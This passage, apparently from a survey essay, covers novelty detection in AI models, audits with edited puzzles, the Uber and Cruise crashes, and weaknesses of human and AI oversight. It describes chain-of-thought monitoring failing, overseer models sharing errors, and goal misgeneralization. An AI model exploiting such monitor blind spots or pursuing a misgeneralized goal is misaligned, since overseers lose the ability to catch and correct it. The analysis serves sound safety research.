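The strongest earlier method averaged 0.838. The new detector did even better on larger photographs, scoring 0.999 when a model trained on human faces was given pictures of animals or microscope images. But new inputs that closely resemble the training data, which a model is most likely to misread as familiar, are still hard to detect. The result for the last pair in the table is less worrying than it looks, because CIFAR-100 includes pictures of people, so the faces weren't entirely new.

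### How training and test choices change the rankings

How well a detector works depends on how the model was trained and on the kind of new input, so an engineer can't just choose the one with the best published score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design and were all trained on ImageNet, but by different recipes. The particular combination of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the recipe or the detector did alone, and the kind of new picture explained 34%.

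SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank. Like several other leading methods, it did especially well on the standard recipe, which researchers usually use when developing detectors. The performance of GRAM, an older method that compares feature statistics from many layers, varied less between recipes.

More accurate classifiers weren't reliably better at detection either. AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 76%, the standard network's level, then declined slightly. Above that level, the correlation between the two was only −0.08, which is much stronger evidence that extra accuracy doesn't help than that it hurts.

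Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors were just finding pictures the classifier had got wrong. This was largely true of the highest softmax probability, which separated new pictures from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 0.68. GRAM scored 0.90 in both cases.

Published scores can also be too high because of how researchers train the detector. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) examined detectors that learn from examples of new pictures. The usual test uses other pictures from the same collection, so a detector can do well by learning to recognise that collection.

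In a stricter test, the detector was trained on several collections of new pictures and then evaluated on a different collection. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of a simple linear detector fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A score that was not fitted to any new pictures reached 0.808, so learning from examples of novelty had made the detector worse at recognising other kinds. On ImageNet, the fitted detector still did slightly better, with 0.917 against 0.891.

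Lee and Kang derive a formula for the gap between the two tests, measured on a standardised scale:

$$\text{gap} = \|\Delta\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift in the average features from familiar pictures to the new collection, and $\theta$ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other collections. If every kind of novelty moved the features in the same direction, $\theta$ would be zero and experience with one kind would carry over to the rest. The formula's predictions correlated with the measured gaps at about 0.97.

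A badly built test can also make a detector look weaker than it is. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traces an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to a mistake in the test. Memos, the supposedly new class, had been in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After retraining without memos, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.911.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

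Li and colleagues argue that these failures all occur because neither output scores nor feature distances measure whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data. Output scores measure uncertainty about which known label applies, and feature distances measure whether the input's features are unusual.

To find out how much of the problem better scoring could solve, researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new pictures, an advantage no real detector has. The remaining errors come from pictures that a linear rule can't separate using the network's features. On a difficult set of new objects, the error was still above 5% for the largest model tested, which was trained on an internet-scale collection. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse than this classifier because they had no information about which features to use.

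They also reject several popular remedies. An ensemble measures the uncertainty about a model's weights that remains after training, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though new kinds of object continue to exist. Adding an "anything else" class helps only with things that resemble its examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

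Balachandran responds directly to the argument and largely supports it. In 19 tests without the memo mistake, a classifier trained with labels separated new inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. Lee and Kang's results also support the argument, since they show that what is learned about one kind of new input can transfer poorly to another.

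The argument applies most strongly to detectors that rely on a classifier's own features. A second model, trained to restore or describe images rather than classify them, may keep details that the classifier ignores, and the results of Javid and colleagues show that such a model can detect much of what classifiers miss. Li and colleagues also doubt generative models, reporting that a large diffusion model's training loss performed very poorly as a novelty score. That loss is close to plain reconstruction error, so their result is weaker evidence against detectors that also measure sensitivity.

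A detector that tests for the wrong property can still be useful if its errors are tolerable in a particular setting. Whether they are tolerable depends heavily on how often new inputs occur.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 inputs are new. A detector catches 95% of them, and it also raises a false alarm on 25% of familiar inputs. It will raise about 9.5 correct alarms and 247.5 false ones, or 257 in total. The probability that an alarm is correct is

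$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.99} \approx 3.7\%$$

If the scores of new and familiar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, this detector's error rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.95, which is higher than the average for any method that Javid and colleagues tested. Their own detector averaged 0.897. At that AUROC, the same calculation gives false alarms on about 44% of familiar inputs, and only 2% of alarms would be correct.

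Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the alarms correct, but the detector misses more new inputs. If the first detector is limited to false alarms on 1% of familiar inputs, it catches about half of the new ones, giving roughly 5 correct alarms and 10 false ones. To catch 95% of new inputs and still have half of its alarms correct, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.998.

If two such detectors made their mistakes independently, requiring them to agree would raise the share of correct alarms from 4% to 13%. But detectors that use the same network's features probably share many mistakes, as reward models trained on the same preference pairs probably do.

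In this example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. About 743 inputs raise no alarm, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of being new, compared with 1 in 100 before the detector is applied. The detector can therefore help clear ordinary cases even though it is bad at identifying new ones.

### Edited pairs as an audit

Few of these scores suit a language model that has received a slightly altered riddle. The words are ordinary, the topic is familiar, and the only new thing may be one condition. Edited pairs can test for the failure directly. An auditor gives the model both versions of each problem and calculates

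$$R = \frac{\text{altered problems that get the original answer}}{\text{problems whose original the model solves}}$$

The test leaves out problems whose original version the model can't solve, because errors on the altered versions may come from inability rather than misreading. It requires only the model's answers, so an outsider can run it on a commercial chatbot.

The result is a failure rate for one kind of change, and it doesn't identify which answers in daily use are wrong. If a model passes all of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate for that kind of change is below 1%. The auditor still learns little about kinds of change they didn't think to test. Developers might train on published pairs, so an auditor should keep some pairs private.

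### Comparing each step with two solutions

In their tests on altered problems, Jang and colleagues also measured where the reasoning went wrong. They split it into paragraphs and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They did the same for the solution to the famous problem and the solution to the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the famous solution:

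$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\big[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big]$$

There are $p$ paragraphs, $r_i$ represents paragraph $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. If 9 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the famous solution, the ratio is 45%.

Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, later parts of the reasoning were more contaminated than earlier ones. This suggests the models often started on the altered problem and drifted towards the famous one, which fits the finding that many had recognised the unusual condition early on.

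The measure is crude because it compares the content of paragraphs rather than their logic, so a model that explains why the famous solution doesn't apply would also get a high ratio. The measure also requires both solutions in advance, so researchers can use it to study the failure but not to monitor a model working on a problem nobody has solved.

### Asking the model to restate the question

Without a known solution, a person or another program can still check for a misreading by having the model restate the question and its conditions before answering, then comparing the restatement with the original. For example, if a model restated "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", the comparison would reveal the substitution before the model did any calculation.

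Jang and colleagues propose automatic restatement as a remedy. Their main experiments don't test it, but they give some reason to doubt it would be enough, since Qwen3-235B nearly always registered the unusual condition and still failed most of the altered puzzles. Such a model could probably restate most of the questions correctly and still drop the condition later. It may therefore be worth also checking the final answer against each condition in the original question.

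### Features that mark known and unknown names

Some language models have internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2 models, some features were active for familiar films, cities, songs and sports players, and others for unfamiliar ones.

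These features affected the models' behaviour. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, a model declined to answer more often. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it was more likely to invent facts about a name it didn't know.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented person.

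The same mechanism can produce an error much like mistaking a new input for a familiar one. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper by other people. Anthropic's explanation is that the familiar name suppressed the model's tendency to decline, even though it couldn't recall a particular paper of his. A monitor that used the known-name features would have missed this error, because the model did know the name.

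For the same reason, these features would probably not reveal an altered puzzle. The cowboy riddle contains no unfamiliar name, whether the cowboy leaves on Sunday or Monday. It is also somewhat uncertain how general the mechanism is, because Anthropic's method for tracing a model's computation gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

### How often models guess

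A model's internal signals help its users only if it declines to answer or expresses doubt. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and reports how often they guess rather than decline when they don't give the correct answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

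Leading models therefore don't have to guess often. But the guessing rate is an incomplete measure of reliability because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly, so a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gets 10% of all questions wrong. A model that answers 40% correctly and guesses on a tenth of the rest gets only 6% wrong, but it leaves 54% unanswered.

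A low rate on factual questions may not carry over to altered problems either. Someone who doesn't know a date can notice that nothing comes to mind, but a model that has mistaken an altered riddle for the original already has an answer, so it may give that answer rather than decline.

### What each method needs

Someone who uses a model through a website can run fewer of these checks than its developer can. The table shows what each method requires and whether it could work on a kind of novelty nobody foresaw.

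| Method | What it requires | Unforeseen novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Output probabilities | Yes, if confidence falls |
| Energy score | Logits | Yes, if the logits shrink |
| Feature distance | Inner features of the model and its training data | Yes, if the features differ |
| Likelihood | A separate generative model of familiar inputs | Yes, but often misses simple inputs |
| Reconstruction error | A separate diffusion model of familiar inputs | Yes, unless the input is easy to restore |
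| Edited pairs | Answers | No |
| Contamination ratio | Written reasoning and both solutions | No |
| Restating the question | Answers | Yes, if the error occurs while reading |
| Known-name features | Inner features | Only unfamiliar names |

Computing likelihood or reconstruction error doesn't require access to the model being monitored, but it does require a good sample of inputs like those the model was trained on. A hospital could collect such a sample for a program that reads one type of scan. For a chatbot trained on much of the internet, only the developer has the training data, and building a second model of all that data would be about as hard as building the chatbot.

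## Human oversight when the situation is new

Many plans for supervising AI rely on the model to alert a person when its confidence is low. These alerts, like any alarm based on low confidence, miss the new cases that the model mistakes for familiar ones.

### Asking only when confidence is low

Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, a person's check costs $c$, and the model gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right. Asking is worthwhile when

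$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If the loss from a wrong label, $L$, is 20 and the loss from human review, $c$, is 1, the model should refer an input to a person whenever its confidence is below 95%. A digit program that labels a capital B "8" with 98% confidence calculates an expected loss of 0.4 and doesn't refer it. The actual loss is 20, because any digit label for a letter is wrong.

Suppose the model handles 10,000 cases under this rule, and 100 of them are new. Its confidence falls below 95% on 5% of the 9,900 ordinary cases, so people review 495 of them. Suppose also that it is unsure about 40 of the new cases and misreads the other 60 as ordinary. If its confidence on those 60 varies as it does on ordinary cases, it sends 3 to people and answers 57 by itself. Raising the threshold until people review 20% of ordinary cases gives them 1,980 to check, but they see only 12 of the 60. For misread cases,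 the rule works no better than checking 20% of cases at random. Managers may not notice, because people also review the 40 new cases the model was unsure about, which makes the rule look effective.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person looks for inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. A confidence threshold can trigger a handover, but catching a new input that the model has mistaken for a damaged familiar one requires error detection. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

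### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", the class for unknown objects. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay still. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her previous positions, so it couldn't detect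 that she was walking across the road.

The car was still 74 metres from the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact. Braking within the software's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres, but the software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, as designed, without alerting the human operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

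The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber had contributed by poorly managing safety and operators' complacency.

The crash only partly fits the pattern of mistaking a new case for a familiar one. The software did sometimes label the woman as unknown, but it assumed that unknown objects were stationary. The changing labels were a sign that none of them fitted, but the system was not designed to use that sign. An alert at the second change, 4.2 seconds before impact, might have given the operator enough time to react, though the same rule would probably have set off many false alarms on ordinary drives.

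### The Cruise taxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi's operator, Cruise (2024), released a law firm's report on the accident and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise commissioned both, but their findings about what happened after the impact are unfavourable to the company.

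The taxi's software had tracked the woman correctly as she crossed the road. But just before the taxi hit her, only her raised leg was in view of the laser sensors used to locate a collision. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact, which triggered a pull-over maneuver rather than an emergency stop. The taxi stopped briefly, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from treating this as a place to stop.

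This is a closer match than the Uber crash because the software responded to an unusual situation, a person lying under the car, as it would to a familiar kind of collision. The recall notice published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the same fault: if the car hits someone low down in front of it, the software may try to pull over when it should stay where it is.

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the first impact either. But an alert driver would have noticed it and not driven on without investigating. The taxi had no driver, and only 8.8 seconds passed between the impact and the final stop. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator saw that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side". Remote staff could have prevented the dragging more easily if the taxi had needed their permission to move after a collision.

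Exponent's analysis also gives 2 to 3 seconds as a driver's typical response time to an unexpected hazard at night. An alert issued when the software recognised the emergency in Tempe would therefore have come too late. A person who relies on the system for an alert can act only in the time left after it detects the problem.

### AI overseers that make the same mistake

A second AI model can check far more decisions than a person can, but it may misread the new case in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

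$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims will be accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 3.7%.

Developers often hope to avoid shared errors by choosing an overseer from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models, using simple classifiers that labeled claims true or false based on each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

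The overseer's accuracy may matter more, because two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is. In the riddle experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 got 65% of altered riddles wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14% wrong, so both can have been wrong on at most 14% of them.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require the correct answers. It presents both models with a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But two models that mistake a four-eared rabbit for an ordinary one would probably accept "this rabbit has two ears" and reject "this rabbit has four ears". Their answers would be consistent, so the test would miss the mistake.

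Adding more overseers also helps less than their number suggests. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors.

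Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. More accurate models make fewer mistakes in total, so they don't necessarily share more errors overall.

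These studies mostly used standard test questions, so they are only indirect evidence about new situations. The altered ant puzzle is a more direct example, since versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all gave the famous answer. Models trained on much of the same text are likely to treat the same cases as familiar.

A separate check can still help. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors when someone else presented them. Even a fresh copy of the same model might therefore catch a reasoning error. It is less likely to catch a misreading, because it would start from the same misleading input.

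### What written reasoning can reveal

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a misreading if the model writes it down, for instance by calling an unusual condition a typing error. If the misreading happens before the reasoning starts, the reasoning may contain no sign of it. For example, a model that misses a dog's fifth leg when processing a picture can still reason soundly about a four-legged dog. To notice the error, the monitor must also see the picture and interpret it correctly.

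A model may also register a detail and then ignore it without explanation. Researchers had hoped that a model's written reasoning would be reliable when the model can't complete a task without it, since the text is then more than a justification added afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring this reasoning could fail even then. The experiments covered only harmless behaviours in models with up to 31 billion parameters, so failure rates may differ in larger models or for dangerous behaviour.

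The paper also points out that a model could get a perfect score on this measure by naming every feature of the input as an influence on its answer. Similarly, a monitor that only checks whether the reasoning mentions an unusual condition would pass a model that mentions the condition and then ignores it.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent could ask a mentor for help when a situation is unlike those in which it has seen the mentor act, even if it is confident about what to do. Theorists have proved that an agent following such a rule can avoid catastrophic errors. Over time, its performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

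The proof assumes that the mentor is available when asked, that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and that the agent can safely apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. The last assumption is the main problem here, because an agent that measures similarity by overall shape will treat a B as close to an 8 and won't consult the mentor. The guarantee holds only if the agent's measure of similarity captures the differences that matter, and an agent that mistakes new cases for familiar ones may lack such a measure.

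Simpler triggers for requesting help sometimes work better. In video-game tests where the goal was no longer in its usual place, sophisticated novelty detectors did worse than a rule that had the agent ask for help after a long time on a level without solving it. That rule doesn't require the agent to recognise anything as new, but it acts too late when a single action can do serious harm.

Another option is to let the agent quit. Researchers told language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. This improved the average safety rating by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But the instruction won't help when an agent mistakes a dangerous situation for a routine one.

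### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study when an agent should ask and when a person should pay attention. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" or "ask" while the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee", and neither sees the other's choice first.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Agent's action goes ahead | Agent's action goes ahead |
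| Agent asks | Agent's action goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Their first theorem assumes that the value each player expects from the game has a shared part, $\Phi$, and another part that the player's own policy can't affect:

$$V^{\text{AI}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}},\pi_{\text{H}}) + U^{\text{AI}}(\pi_{\text{H}}), \qquad V^{\text{H}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{AI}},\pi_{\text{H}}) + U^{\text{H}}(\pi_{\text{AI}})$$

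Here $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{H}}$ are the policies of the agent and the human. If the agent gains by asking less often, $\Phi$ must have risen, which benefits the human too. A second assumption, the "ask-burden" condition, ensures that a fall in the human's other term doesn't cancel this benefit. Under both assumptions, a change towards autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human.

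The second theorem assumes that both players receive the same reward, with penalties for safety violations and for oversight. It proves that some safe pair of policies needs the least oversight of all safe pairs. With that pair, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, as long as the change keeps the pair safe.

In one experiment, Overman and Bayati added lava to a fixed agent's shortest route after its training. The agent learned to ask a simulated human for help when it was near the lava, and the human learned to oversee it there. This eliminated the safety violations, even though the human only chose at random among moves that avoided the lava. The researchers also reduced safety violations in simulated office and household tasks, with one 30-billion-parameter language model as the agent and another as the human.

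The main objection is that the human can't override an agent that chooses to play. This restriction is deliberate and models settings where forced intervention is impractical. But an agent that mistakes a danger for something routine then never gives the human a chance to correct it. The theorems concern the players' actual values, so they don't cover an agent that misjudges those values in a new situation. The lava was new to the original agent, but the players learned when to ask by encountering it repeatedly.

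### When the reading is right but the aim is wrong

An agent can also fail in a new situation without misreading it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that keep their abilities in a new setting but use them to pursue a goal the designers didn't intend, even though the designers gave correct feedback in training.

In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, another player showed it the order, so it learned to follow that player. The researchers then replaced that player with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and collected penalties, although its input included the reward it had just received. It still moved skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure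 of ability.

Better information may correct an agent that misreads a situation, but an agent that has learned the wrong aim may describe the situation accurately and still act badly. In that case, a novelty alarm will help only if it brings in a person who can change what the agent does. Asking the agent to describe the situation can help tell which problem it has, but agents that only play games can't answer, and a language model's description may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

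Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?". It may have treated the sum as another problem with unknowns, or it may have learned to always ask a question first. Their definition doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it concerns behaviour and doesn't require the model to have an internal goal.

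### Training on more situations

More varied training can remove a particular failure of either kind. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples and used shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them during training, and kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games also experienced the later, monster-free part, and switched to apples much as they should.

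Developers can add to the training data only situations they think of or happen to collect. The world also changes, so some situations will arise that did not exist at the time of training. Training a language model on many invented emergencies may also teach it to mistake real ones for tests.

### Looking for hazards before they happen

Hazard analysis starts from the harm rather than the data. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers already use for safety-critical systems. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and look for ways each could occur.

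For the Uber car, one unsafe action would be failing to brake for a person in the road. Analysts would then ask how the software could be wrong about the road, and could list an undetected change from the conditions it was built for as one cause. The method suits such accidents because, as Barrett and colleagues stress, a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. Uber's software discarded old positions and delayed braking as its designers had specified.

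Analysts can still overlook a hazard, for much the same reason that developers leave it out of the training data. But they don't always have to predict the exact situation. For example, a rule could require a driverless car to stay still after any collision until someone confirms that the area around and under it is clear. That rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, whatever kind of impact the software had recorded. However, a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another crash. Barrett and colleagues also limit their analysis to a simple type of control system in operation, and leave systems with several AI agents for later work.

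### People who also see what they expect

All these proposals depend on a person noticing the problem when given the chance. If new cases are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good detector, and people who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss them. Designers can also respond to false alarms by suppressing the system's reaction, as Uber did with its braking delay, but this removes true warnings too. People may not pay attention even when there are few alarms. The Uber operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards the console where she had put her phone.

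People can also misread new cases as familiar ones. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise's managers focused on correcting reports that the taxi had caused the first collision. One vice-president, who showed the full video to the mayor's office, told investigators that she hadn't noticed the dragging. She showed it over a poor connection and had reason to protect herself, so her account is weak evidence, but it fits the experiment in which people relied more on plausibility when they had to do sums at the same time.

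Reviewers who see the model's answer first might be more likely to mistake a new case for a damaged familiar one, because the answer suggests the familiar reading. They could instead describe the case before seeing the answer. This would take longer, so an organisation might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse and for a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because it includes cases in which the model was confident.

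### What safety evaluations can show

Like an audit with edited pairs, a safety evaluation says little about kinds of new case that nobody included. If a type of situation makes up a share $q$ of real use, a random test of $n$ cases will contain no example of it with probability

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}$$

If a situation occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of not including it. In a service with 10 million uses a day, it would occur about 100 times daily.

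Before the 2023 accident, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record was good evidence that such injuries were rare, but it included no example of what a car would do after hitting someone. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case". It was rare, but the software's response to it had severe consequences.

Evaluators can learn more by testing the safeguards separately from the model's ability to recognise a situation. They can feed a simulated car a false reading, such as a frontal impact reported as a side impact, and check whether the car stays still. They can also slip altered cases into a reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 12 of 40, the organisation knows that its human check misses most errors of that kind, even if it can't predict which new situation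 will cause the next one.
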